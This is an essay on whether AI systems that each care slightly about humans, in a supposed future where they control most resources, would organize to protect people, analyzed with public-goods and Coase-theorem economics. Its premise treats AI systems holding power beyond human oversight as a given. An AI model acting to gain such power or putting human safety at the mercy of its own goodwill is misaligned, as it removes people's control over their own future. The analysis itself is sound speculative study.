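# AI coalitions on behalf of humans: small stakes, holdouts and organizing costs

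## Many AI systems that each care slightly about humans

A coalition for humans is a group of AI systems that agree to share the burden of protecting or benefiting people. No such group exists today. The idea concerns possible futures in which AI systems control most of the land, energy and computing power. Here we assume that many systems hold power, that none can rule alone, and that each pursues aims that have little to do with people. In other such futures, a single system dominates and the fate of humans depends on what that system wants.

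Each system also has slight concern for humans, meaning that it puts a small positive weight on human welfare, far below the weight on its other goals. Whether real systems would have even that much is a separate question. A system's stake is the most it would give up to protect humans, measured in a resource such as computing power. If it would give up at most four units, its stake is four.

An AI system may have a real stake in protecting humans but one too small to make it act alone. If protection takes more resources than any single system's stake justifies, no system will provide it alone, even if their combined stakes would justify several times the resources needed. This problem is well known in the economics of public goods.

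### Human welfare as a moral public good

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists call a good public if it is non-rival (one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it). If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. The definition does not depend on whether a government or a private firm supplies the good.

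For AI systems that care slightly about humans, human safety would have both properties of a public good. One system does not value living humans less because another values them too, and the systems that contributed to keeping humans safe cannot exclude the others from the benefit.

Sally uses the streetlight, though, while an AI system may care about humans without using them for anything. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "moral public good" for cases like this, in which many parties want something to exist for its own sake. But if a party wants to be the one who helped, its contribution gives it something that non-contributors do not get, and Forethought counts that warm glow as a private good. A system that cared about its own record of kindness would therefore have less reason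 to leave the helping to others.

The term comes from *Moral public goods* (2020) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who illustrated it with an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together take about 90 percent of all income. A noble cares about himself as much as he cares about all the peasants combined, so each peasant matters a millionth as much to him as he himself does. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

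Suppose a noble considers giving one coin to the peasants. The coin would do them 10,000 times as much good as it does him, but he values their good at a millionth of his own. The gift is therefore worth only a hundredth of a coin to him, so he keeps the coin. Now suppose a law takes one coin from each of a thousand nobles and gives the money to the peasants. Each noble still loses one coin, but the peasants receive a thousand, which is worth ten coins to him. Every noble therefore favours the law, even though none would give on his own.

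The nobles would keep favouring higher taxes until their total income fell to about that of the peasants. With these numbers, that means a flat tax of roughly 45 percent, with the proceeds shared equally. Christiano mentions a 90 percent tax, which a noble would also prefer to no tax, but only slightly.

This pattern appears only if a noble's concern for peasants falls within a certain range. He would start giving on his own if he cared a hundred times more about each peasant, and he would oppose even a small tax if he cared less than a tenth as much as he does. These limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which is the number of nobles. The more parties share a concern, the weaker it can be and still justify joint action. In Forethought's illustration, a million people each value a shared good a thousand times less than their private projects. If they all switch their spending to the shared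 good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, and so ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards.

Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to pay to relieve poverty "provided everyone else did".

In the kingdom, a ruler can provide that assurance by force. Christiano thought force was essential, and he rejected the libertarian claim that private gifts could help the poor just as well as taxes. AI systems that share power have no ruler above them, so they must rely on agreement to help humans.

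### One hundred systems

In the encyclopedia's two-person example of the problem, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays the full cost, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both gain nothing.

Suppose there are 100 identical AI systems, each with a stake of 4 units in protecting humans, and that protection takes 98 units in all. The stakes add up to 400, so the systems together would gain a net 302 from protecting humans. With equal shares, each system contributes 0.98 and nets 3.02. A system acting alone would give up 98 to get 4, so no system protects humans alone.

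The minimum coalition is the smallest group whose combined stakes cover the cost. Here it needs only 25 of the hundred systems, because the stakes of 25 systems total 100, while those of 24 total 96.

| Who pays | Share of each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0 |
| 1 system | 98 | −94 | 4 |
| 24 systems | 4.08 | −0.08 | 4 |
| 25 systems | 3.92 | 0.08 | 4 |
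| 50 systems | 1.96 | 2.04 | 4 |
| All 100 systems | 0.98 | 3.02 | – |

Whenever humans are protected, the total gain is 302 units, and the size of the coalition affects only who pays for the protection. With 25 payers, the members gain a total of 2 units after paying, while the 75 outsiders gain a total of 300.

A stake of 4 is slight in that it is too small for any one system to provide protection alone, which would take a stake above 98. Below 0.98, protection would not be worthwhile even for all hundred systems together. The problem exists only between these two values, which again differ by a factor equal to the number of parties.

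Unlike in the kingdom, where every coin does a little good and no single noble makes much difference, protection here is all or nothing. A single system can therefore be pivotal, meaning that its choice to join or leave decides whether humans get protection at all. Its best choice depends heavily on what it expects the others to do. If it expects exactly 24 others to contribute, it does better to join them, though only by 0.08, but if it expects 25 others to contribute, it does better to stay out.

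The example's numbers also depend on each system comparing the value of protection with the resources it requires. People often behave differently. Forethought observes that they rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. If AI systems likewise set aside a fixed share of their resources for humans, each would spend something on its own, and a deal to split the spending would not raise the total.

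### Free riders and holdouts

A free rider stays out of a deal because it can enjoy the result without contributing. In the example, the 75 outsiders are free riders, and each does fifty times better than a coalition member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some parties contribute while others free ride from cases where everyone waits for someone else and the good is never produced. Only the second case is a disaster for humans, because a coalition of 25 protects them as well as a coalition of 100 would.

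A holdout is a party whose consent is necessary for a deal and who withholds it to get better terms. In the standard case, a developer wants adjoining plots for one large project, and every owner knows that the project cannot go ahead without his plot. The economist Thomas Miceli (2009), in *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use*, modelled free riding and holding out to contrast them. In an illustrative version of his case with two landowners, each plot is worth 10 by itself, the pair is worth 26, and delay costs 2. If both owners sell now, each gets 13. If one sells now and the other waits, the early seller gets 10 and the late one 16. If both wait, each gets 12. Waiting pays better whatever the other owner does, so both wait and together lose 2.

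The sale does eventually happen in that model, but Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, showed how a sale can fail altogether. Suppose two plots are worth 10 each to their owners, 25 together to a buyer, and nothing to the buyer singly. The buyer deals with one owner at a time and cannot undo a purchase. Once he has bought the first plot, he cannot recover what he paid, and the second owner can bargain for half of the remaining gain of 15, which makes the second plot's price 17.5. The buyer can then pay the first owner at most 7.5 without losing money, but that owner wants at least 10. A buyer who foresees this never starts, although the project would create 5 in value. This failure depends on sales being final. If the buyer may cancel the first purchase when the second falls through, Miceli and Segerson find that the deal goes ahead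 and the three parties split the gain equally.

A free rider benefits if the deal goes ahead without its contribution, while a holdout has power only because the deal needs its consent. Miceli describes free riding as a failure on the buyers' side, where too few people pay, and holding out as a failure on the sellers' side, where too few people agree to sell. The usual remedies, which both require a state, are taxation for free riding and eminent domain for holdouts. Taxation forces people to buy a public good, and eminent domain forces owners to sell their land at a fair price.

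Economists do not always distinguish holdouts from free riders. In *Concordance among holdouts*, Kominers and Weyl (2011) use "holdout problem" for both public goods and land assembly, and argue that in rich environments large numbers of self-interested people cannot provide a public good by voluntary, self-financing means. The narrower sense of "holdout" is more useful for the hundred systems because it depends on who can block what. As long as all hundred are available, no single refusal can stop the deal, since the other 99 have combined stakes of 396 and need only 98. A system that stays out is then a free rider. If only 25 systems are willing to talk, each is pivotal and can hold out. So can a system that controls something nobody else can supply, such as the territory where the humans live.

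### Organizing costs

The 98 units cover only the protection itself, and organizing costs come on top of that. A system must find others that share its concern, which may be hard if concern for humans is not visible from outside. The parties must negotiate what counts as protection and who contributes how much. Somebody has to verify, perhaps for a very long time, that the members contributed and that the humans are safe. The parties also need a way to enforce the deal against a member that stops contributing.

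David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that organizing gets harder as a group grows. Two neighbours, he wrote, can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily learn what the other thinks and each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, because they would find it hard to agree on so complicated a plan and harder still to carry it out, and each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Hume describes two separate obstacles here. The first is the difficulty of planning and carrying out the work, which would exist even if all thousand people meant to do their share. The second is free riding, which would remain even if communication took no effort. The two neighbours avoid free riding because each is pivotal, meaning that the project fails without him.

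An attendance cost is an organizing cost that a party incurs before it knows whether a deal will be struck. To take part in the talks, a system might have to reveal its plans to the others or set aside computing power to study their proposals. The Coase theorem claims that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) points out that when parties must incur costs before they can negotiate, each may decline, and then the talks never begin. They could first negotiate over who covers the attendance costs, but that negotiation has attendance costs of its own. How much the hundred systems could lose this way depends on how large the attendance costs are and how many systems take part.

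### The question and the main answers

Would powerful AI systems, each with a small stake in human welfare and with no government above them, organize to protect humans?

One pessimistic view is that organizing costs and free riding would leave humans unprotected, even though every system would prefer that they be protected. The opposite view is that systems able to run such a world could also strike the bargain. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which discusses coalitions of humans and AI systems, lists what efficient bargaining requires, including a good model of the world, knowledge of one's own interests and trusted assurance that the others will keep their word. Others argue that no coalition is necessary, because one system that cared enough could fund the protection alone. Forethought, writing about how future people might fund the goods they share, doubts that voluntary contracts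 can overcome free riding and has more hope for governments that can tax.

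## The case that organizing costs would defeat slight concern

The pessimistic view goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups usually fail to organize, even when every member would gain, unless somebody forces the members to contribute or rewards them individually for contributing. This contradicted the common assumption that people who share an interest will organize to pursue it. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the total benefit, and a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for everything themselves. Organizing also costs more, and the group has to pay that cost before it gets any of the benefit.

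Olson thought that existing large organizations had found ways round the problem. Labour unions pressed for compulsory membership, and American farm organizations offered their members cheap insurance. Lobbying for the whole group was a by-product, funded by members who had joined for other reasons.

The hundred systems in the earlier example look like one of Olson's unorganized groups. Each would get 4 of the 400 units of benefit, at least 25 contributors are needed, and nobody can force any system to contribute.

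### Attendance comes before bargaining

An obvious reply to Olson is that the systems could sign a contract obliging all of them to pay, since each would come out ahead. Olson and the economist Avinash Dixit took up this reply in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, a 1997 working paper published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2000. The paper argues that the reply leaves out what "voluntary" means. If nobody can compel a party to negotiate, each party first decides on its own whether to take part, and then only those who take part bargain. This two-stage model is called a participation game.

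Dixit and Olson assume, in the optimist's favor, that those who attend the second stage bargain efficiently and can enforce their agreement at no cost. Any failure therefore comes from who attends. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, identify two assumptions in this definition of voluntariness. The first is that a party can refuse to hear or answer offers for as long as it likes, and the second is that a party that stays away cannot leave an offer for the others. They think the first should be uncontroversial but call the second debatable.

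Solving the game for the hundred systems starts with the bargaining. If at least 25 systems attend, they protect humans, with equal shares. Otherwise, nothing happens. Every system can foresee this when it decides whether to attend.

Suppose for now that attending is free. Then one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no system would want to change on its own, is for exactly 25 systems to attend, which keeps humans safe. If one of the 25 left, the deal would collapse and that system would lose its gain of 0.08. An outsider that joined as the twenty-sixth would get 0.23 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for no system to attend, since a system that attended alone would achieve nothing. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes in their public-goods model that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

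There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to pick 25 systems out of a hundred, and every system would much rather be one of the 75 that don't attend. If the systems are identical and decide at the same moment, they have no basis for choosing which 25 should attend.

Each system might decide at random whether to attend. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, every system attends with some probability, set so that attending and staying away are equally good on average. Attending helps a system only when exactly 24 others attend, and then it gains 0.08. If 25 others attend, it wastes about 3.77, which is 47 times as much, so the two options are equally good only if attendance is very rare. For the hundred systems, the probability is about 0.7 percent each, so on average fewer than one attends, and the chance that 25 do is below one in 10³⁰. Healy (2007) notes in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*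 that in Dixit and Olson's own mixed-strategy equilibrium, the probability of an efficient outcome drops as the number of parties grows.

A fixed order of speaking would solve this part of the problem, so an optimist could argue that the systems need only a list that sets the order. If they announced their decisions publicly, one after another, the first 75 would decline and the last 25 would join, because each of the last 25 would see that the deal fails without it.

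### An attendance cost of 0.1

The list stops working once attendance has a cost. Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model, and the hundred systems illustrate this clearly. Suppose each system that attends incurs a cost of 0.1 units, which it cannot recover if the talks fail.

| Others who attend | Net gain from attending | Net gain from staying away |
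|---|---|---|
| 23 or fewer | −0.10 | 0 |
| 24 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 49 | 1.94 | 4 |
| 99 | 2.92 | 4 |

In every row the system does better by staying away. A system that would complete a coalition of 25 gains 0.08 from the deal but loses 0.1 by attending. If 26 attend, none is pivotal, so each would prefer to leave the deal to the other 25. No equilibrium, pure or mixed, protects humans, because a system has no reason to attend even occasionally if attending is worse whatever the others do. An agreed order of speaking does not help either, since the last 25 now decline like everyone before them.

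Twenty-five attendance costs total 2.5 units, less than 1 percent of the joint gain of 302 units that the systems lose.

The difficulty comes partly from how well the attendees bargain. Once 25 systems have spent their 0.1, they can't recover it, so they go ahead for the remaining 0.08 each. A twenty-sixth system can count on this and stay at home. If the 25 could commit in advance to walk out unless more systems came, staying at home would be riskier. But that commitment is also an agreement, and they would have to attend something to make it. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) describes a general version of this regress, which the literature calls the second-order dilemma of public goods. An arrangement to fund a public good is itself a kind of public good, so people have a reason to free ride on it too.

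### How small the attendance cost must be

The example's result might hold only because its numbers are convenient. A general bound, derived here rather than taken from Dixit and Olson, helps to check this.

Let v be each system's stake, C the cost of protection and m the number of systems in the minimum coalition. A coalition with one fewer member could not cover the cost, so (m − 1)v is less than C. The whole coalition's surplus, mv − C, is therefore less than v. If the m members split that surplus equally, each gets less than v/m. The m stakes do cover the cost, so m is at least C/v, and v/m is at most v²/C.

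An attendance cost of v²/C or more therefore rules out any deal. In the example, v²/C is 16/98, or about 0.16, which is about twice the true limit of 0.08.

| Stake (v) | Minimum coalition (m) | Joint gain of 100 systems | Ceiling v²/C | Surplus per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 702 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 25 | 302 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 49 | 102 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 0.01 | 0 |

Halving the concern cuts the ceiling to a quarter. The surplus per member changes less smoothly, because it depends on how closely a whole number of stakes matches the cost. At a stake of 2, 49 systems cover the 98 units exactly, with nothing left over, so any attendance cost would keep them away, even though all hundred systems together would gain 102.

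The bound does not depend on the number of systems. A million systems with a stake of 4 each would jointly gain almost four million units, but each could still bear an attendance cost of no more than 0.08. The bound tightens quickly when a fixed amount of concern is spread over more systems. If a thousand systems, rather than a hundred, share the total stake of 400, each has a stake of 0.4. The joint gain is still 302, but the bound falls by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0016.

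The argument does not require equal shares. Under any split, every member must be pivotal, or it would leave, and must get back at least its attendance cost. So the coalition's total attendance costs must be less than one member's stake. If a coalition needed a million members, each could spend less than a millionth of its stake on finding out whether a deal was possible.

This is why slight concern is the hard case. In the radio-station example, Bob and Sally could each spend up to a quarter of what the station was worth to them on attending the talks, but each of the hundred systems can spend only a fiftieth of its stake. The pessimist's argument holds even if negotiation costs fall, provided they fall more slowly than the square of the concern. Optimists reply that very capable systems might cut transaction costs enormously, and the bound doesn't rule that out.

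Fixed costs of taking part also matter in the wider debate over Olson's claim about large groups. *Public good provision with participation costs* (Conlon and Pecorino, 2022) recounts that an earlier model had overturned the claim for rival goods by assuming that each further unit a member contributes costs it more than the last. Many small contributions are then cheaper than a few large ones, which favours large groups. A fixed cost of taking part reduces this advantage, because every small contributor has to pay it. Economists who added such a cost to the model concluded that provision in large groups must fall to zero if the good is highly rival, but continues if rivalry is low enough. Conlon and Pecorino show that the conclusion about low rivalry is incorrect. Human safety is not rival at all, so this result makes its non-rivalry less reassuring than it first seems.

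### Costs that fall due later

The 0.1 cost is a problem because the systems pay it before they know whether there will be a deal. Suppose instead that attendance is free and each system pays 0.1 when it signs the contract, perhaps towards monitoring.

Protection is then worth 3.9 to each signatory. Its total value to 25 systems is 97.5, which is not enough for them to sign, but its value to 26 is 101.4, so they do. Each of the 26 is pivotal and nets about 0.13, so none of them wants to leave. The same 0.1 that prevented the deal before now makes the coalition one member larger.

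Signing costs can be very high before they prevent an agreement. At any signing cost below 3.02, some coalition is still willing to go ahead, even if, at the extreme, it must include all hundred systems. The limit for attendance costs was 0.08, nearly 38 times lower. A single figure for "transaction costs" is therefore not much use in judging the pessimistic view. Searching for partners, revealing plans and studying proposals come early. Verification and enforcement come mostly after signing, and although they may be the largest costs, they do not keep systems from attending in this way.

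Existing negotiations might also absorb some of the early organizing costs. Systems that share power would presumably negotiate about land and energy already, and adding the protection of humans to the agenda might take almost no extra effort. Protection would then be a by-product in Olson's sense. A system could still free-ride by sitting out that item, but the systems would be back in the version of the game where 25 attend if they can settle which 25.

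### Promises from those who stay away

In Dixit and Olson's model, a party that stays away also cannot leave an offer behind. Ellingsen and Paltseva use an example of two families on an island without electricity to show what difference such an offer can make. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But suppose family A refuses to take part, knowing that it can buy access later and that the two families will then split the value of that access equally. Family B then does best by buying the poor cable, which leaves B with a gain of 5 and A with 10. A therefore gains more by staying away, and the island ends up with the worse cable.

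If A could leave a binding promise to pay 1.5 towards the good cable, B would buy it and net 5.5, and A would net 10.5. Both families would gain from the promise, even though A would still skip the talks.

The same device works for the hundred systems when attendance costs 0.1. Each member of a 25-system coalition would lose 0.02, for a total of 0.5. An outsider gets 4 if the coalition forms and nothing if it does not, so it could pay slightly more than 0.02 to each of the first 25 systems to attend and still gain almost 3.5. Each system would prefer that another make the offer, but any of them would gain by making it if no other did.

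So the bare calculation overstates the pessimistic case, but a sponsor can raise the limit only so far. It will spend at most its own stake v, which adds at most v/m to what each member can bear. The ceiling rises from v²/C to at most 2v²/C and still falls with the square of the concern. In the example, a deal is possible at attendance costs up to 0.24 with a sponsor, compared with 0.08 without one. Raising the limit further would take several sponsors acting together, and they would face attendance costs of their own. The sponsor also needs a way to make its promise binding. Ellingsen and Paltseva warn that promises do not guarantee efficiency, citing earlier work in which two players who could make unilateral promises before a game still did not generally reach an efficient outcome.

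### Unequal stakes

A hundred identical systems are close to the worst case for organizing. Suppose the total stake is still 400, but four systems have 40 each and the other 96 have 2.5 each. No system can justify the 98 units alone, but any three of the four large ones can, with 22 left over. Each of the three nets about 7.3 and could bear an attendance cost up to that amount, about ninety times the limit for identical systems. The fourth large system and the 96 small ones benefit without contributing. Olson also noticed this pattern and described it as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

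How much humans could rely on slight concern therefore depends on how it is distributed as well as how much there is. If many AI systems descended from a few similar models, their stakes might be nearly equal, which would make organizing harder. Differences in stakes also suggest which systems should attend, making it easier to choose among 10²³ possible coalitions.

Unequal burdens, by contrast, encourage holdouts. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that a party that expects to carry more than the average share has a stronger reason to stay out.

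The systems may not know one another's stakes. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups whose members have private information and that succeed only if some fraction of members take part at a cost. They looked for the best organization among those in which members report honestly and do what the organization asks. As such a group becomes very large, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction shrinks. Where the chance approaches zero, it does so slowly, and at any finite size an organized group has some chance of success while an unorganized one has none. Large numbers therefore don't rule out success, but these results require an organization, and the pessimist doubts that the systems would ever set one up.

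### Partial protection and more than two parties

The argument so far applies to all-or-nothing protection. If each extra unit contributed helps humans further, free riding leaves them worse off even when a coalition forms.

Okada recounts a four-player example from Ellingsen and Paltseva's later work. Each player has a budget M, and each unit contributed gives every player 0.4 units. No one would contribute alone, because a contributor gives up 1 unit to get back 0.4. If all four join and contribute everything, each ends up with 1.6M. If one stays away, each unit is still worth 1.2 units to the other three combined, so they contribute everything and end up with 1.2M each, while the absentee ends up with 2.2M.

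Full participation is therefore not stable, since a player gets 2.2M by leaving and only 1.6M by staying. The coalition of three is stable, because if one member left, the other two would value a unit at only 0.8 between them and would contribute nothing. The good gets three quarters of the funding that would be best for the group. With a hundred systems, each valuing a unit spent on humans at 4/98, the coalition would stop at 25 members, and humans would get a quarter of what the hundred would jointly choose, even with no attendance cost.

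In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen proved that when two players can contract freely, every consistent equilibrium is efficient, even if participation is voluntary. Consistent equilibria exclude failures where the parties merely miss a deal that all of them would prefer. With more than two players, in some situations every consistent equilibrium is inefficient, and public goods tend to be underfunded because some parties strategically stay out of the contract. The number of players matters because when one of two parties walks out, nobody is left to make an agreement without him, whereas in a larger group the others may go ahead.

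This is a stronger claim than Dixit and Olson's. Their model has efficient equilibria, so a critic could fairly ask why intelligent parties would not find one. Here no efficient equilibrium exists. But the theorem shows only that this can happen, not that every group larger than two will fail.

Some defenders of free bargaining reject all public-goods examples. They say that the claim that bargaining is efficient assumes well-defined property rights, including the right to exclude, and that public goods lack these by definition. Ellingsen and Paltseva designed the cable example to meet this objection, since a family can deny its neighbour access to a cable. The objection has little force for the hundred systems anyway, because human safety is non-excludable and a theorem that assumes exclusion would not apply to it.

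### Repeated rounds

Okada thinks the four-player example stops too early. When three players contribute and one rides free, the four have 5.8M in total. They could have 6.4M if the fourth also contributed, so all four would gain by reopening the contract. If they split the extra 0.6M equally, the three original contributors would end up with 1.35M each and the former free rider with 2.35M.

In *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, Okada (2022) models negotiations in which everyone who has stayed out gets another chance to join in each round, and the existing contract stays in force until the enlarged group agrees on a better one. If the probability that negotiations break off after a round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Whatever that probability, everyone ends up in the coalition after finitely many rounds unless negotiations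 break off first. This second result holds in every pure-strategy equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current members and contract.

That is a serious answer to the problem of partial protection, but it helps less with attendance costs, because Okada assumes that the players can write binding contracts at no cost. Suppose that the hundred systems had ten rounds in which to join, with an attendance cost of 0.1 for each system that joined. In the tenth round nobody joins, since even a system that completed the coalition would lose 0.02. In the ninth round everyone knows that nobody will join later, so nobody joins then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

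Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that many rounds of negotiation can produce efficiency if joining is irreversible and staying out is not. But they reject that assumption, arguing that a party that can only postpone its answer is being kept in the negotiation against its will, and that participation is voluntary only if parties are free to leave for good. If players may leave and stay away until the deadline has passed, the inefficiency in their model of shared infrastructure returns however many rounds there are. Recruiting members one at a time does not remove it either. Each new member raises the quality of the shared good, which makes staying outside more attractive to the next candidate, who must then be paid more to join. In the single-round version, the founder signs up just one other member.

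Okada disagrees with Ellingsen and Paltseva mainly about whether a party can commit to staying out for good. Ellingsen and Paltseva's model would fit an AI system that could provably stop itself from considering offers until after the deadline. If the system would reconsider when asked again, Okada's model would fit better.

### Participation games in the laboratory

Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as a laboratory experiment. As the theory predicts, outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation did less damage than Dixit and Olson had predicted. This was particularly true with more players, where the damage should be greatest on the pessimistic view. Letting the players communicate beforehand made little difference.

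Another experiment, by Kosfeld and colleagues (2009) and cited by Okada, suggests why groups might do better than the theory allows. Groups of four could set up an institution to fund a public good. Subjects were reluctant to go ahead when some members had stayed out, and about 75 percent of the successful institutions included everyone. The attendees in Dixit and Olson's theory, by contrast, would have taken any deal that left them slightly better off.

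A little of that reluctance would be enough for the hundred systems. Suppose that each refuses any deal that gives it less than 0.2 units, not counting the 0.1 it has already spent on attending. Twenty-five attendees would then turn down a deal that gave them 0.08 each. Twenty-six would accept, because each would get 0.23, and every one of them would be pivotal and would net 0.13 after subtracting the 0.1 spent on attending. Each of the 25 would lose only 0.08 by refusing the smaller deal. The refusal has to be predictable, though, because a twenty-sixth system that expected the other 25 to accept the smaller deal would still stay home.

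## The case that capable AI systems would reach agreement anyway

Optimists think the pessimistic argument describes poor negotiators. In the example, an attendance cost of 0.1 units each keeps a hundred AI systems from a joint gain of 302 units. Systems able to run most of the world's economy would notice that loss and look for a way to avoid it. Optimists start from the Coase theorem.

### What the Coase theorem promises

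In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase used the example of cattle that trample a neighbour's crops to argue that, when the two sides can bargain, the law affects who pays but not whether the rancher keeps the cattle. Suppose that adding a third steer to the herd would earn the rancher 5 dollars and ruin 3 dollars' worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he pays 3 and still keeps the steer. If he isn't liable, he also keeps it, because the farmer would have to offer at least 5 to be rid of it, which is more than he loses. If the steer earned only 2, the rancher would give it up in both cases, because he would lose money on it if he were liable, and the farmer could pay him 2.50 to give it up if he weren't.

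The Coase theorem has dozens of versions, some of which contradict each other. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) settles on one he considers provable, in which rational parties will use resources efficiently if transactions cost nothing, whoever held the rights at the start. The stronger claim that they will use resources in the same way under any starting rights needs two more assumptions. Changes in wealth must not alter what people want at the margin, and nobody's wealth may limit how fully they can express what something is worth to them.

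For the hundred systems, the theorem predicts that humans will be safe, because the combined stakes of 400 exceed the 98 units that protection requires. If the stakes added up to 90, the theorem would predict that nobody protects humans, because "efficient" refers only to what the bargaining parties want. Humans would value their own survival far above 98 units, but if they own almost nothing, they can't offer that much. This wealth limit, which Medema's version has to assume away, is why the AI systems' slight concern for humans matters so much.

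Whether the theorem holds also depends on what "transactions cost nothing" means. If it means only that meetings, messages and paperwork are free, the theorem is false, because parties can still bluff, threaten and free ride. Medema uses a broader definition that includes complete property rights and free information, so everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else. Free riding then disappears, but only because the definition excludes whatever makes it possible. Medema concludes that the theorem is a benchmark and shouldn't be read as a prediction. Coase used it in much the same way. He called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption" and spent about two thirds of his article on a world where coordination is costly.

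So the theorem alone can't settle the dispute. The optimist also has to show that AI systems would come close enough to the benchmark.

### Gains that grow with numbers

More parties make bargaining harder, but they can also increase the gains from it. In Forethought's example, a million people each value a shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects, and each gains a thousandfold if they all switch to the shared good. In general, switching is worthwhile when the number of parties exceeds the ratio of the private value to the shared one.

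Forethought also works through a larger case, with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. In it, each person's welfare is the square root of the number of dollars they spend on basics such as food and shelter, plus 0.025 for each dollar they spend on private projects, plus five trillionths for each dollar anyone spends on the shared good.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
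|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | All the rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each of the 10 billion people has $10,000. On their own, they each spend $400 on basics and put the other $9,600 into private projects, because beyond $400 another dollar of basics adds less than the 0.025 it would add in a private project. Under an agreement, when one person gives a dollar to the shared good, everybody else does too. The shared good then gets $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to each person. That is twice what a dollar in a private project adds, so people stop funding private projects and even cut their basics to $100. Each person's welfare rises from 260 to 505.

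The result holds only above a sharp threshold. Each person values a private dollar 5 billion times as much as a shared one, so with 4 billion people the same agreement would be worth only 0.02 per dollar to each, and nobody would want it. Above the threshold, the strength of each party's concern matters less than one might expect, which is encouraging if AI systems care only slightly.

The shared good in Forethought's model can absorb any amount of money, but protecting humans in the hundred-system example takes only 98 units. Adding systems therefore lowers each one's share of the cost but can't raise its gain above its stake of 4. Each system nets 3.02 when there are a hundred, and would net just under 4 if there were a million. Adding systems would produce the much larger gains in Forethought's model only if the systems wanted something that could keep growing, such as the number of flourishing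 human lives.

The result also depends on what the parties want besides the shared good. Forethought assumes that people value each extra unit of private projects as much as the last. It tested other assumptions and found that several weaken the conclusion. The conclusion fails most clearly when a party sets aside a fixed share of its budget for shared goods, whatever they cost. A party might behave this way if its mind worked like two factions, one selfish and one altruistic, that have bargained over the budget and each spend their own part.

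Spreading power more widely can reduce the resources that go to the shared good. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each party wants only one unit for itself, which it values at 1. Each also values a unit of the shared good at 0.005. A dictator would keep one unit and give 999 to the shared good. A hundred parties who coordinate would each keep one and give 900 in total, because if they all gave up their last unit, the extra 100 units of the shared good would be worth only 0.5 to each. Forethought still expects unlimited private wants to dominate in the long run, since rich agents quickly satisfy the limited ones.

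Competition between shared goods is a further difficulty for humans. Forethought describes a nationalist who values his country's benefit a hundred times more than a universal good. He would rather join a deal with a billion compatriots than one with 10 billion people. AI systems might likewise all care slightly about humans and slightly more about something else, such as mathematics or minds like their own. If each additional unit of a good were worth as much to them as the last, they would put everything into the best one. Humans are safer if protecting them takes few resources and the systems eventually gain little from more mathematics.

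### Why organizing might get cheaper

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. Human negotiators are usually impatient because their time is scarce. Software is limited mainly by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once, start them long before a decision is due and keep them going for longer. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that AI could process many views in parallel, offer private channels for concerns and supply a neutral arbiter. The arbiter could help a hundred identical systems settle which 25 of them should pay, which they can't easily do on their own.

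In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025) imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' AI agents form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price. He suggests that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

If "pennies" means ten cents, the cost falls by a factor of 100,000. The highest attendance cost a coalition can bear is proportional to the square of each member's concern, so a saving that large offsets concern about 316 times weaker. In the example, each stake would fall from 4 units to about 0.013, and the minimum coalition would grow from 25 systems to about 7,700. Savings on this scale would answer much of the pessimists' argument about attendance costs, provided enough systems exist.

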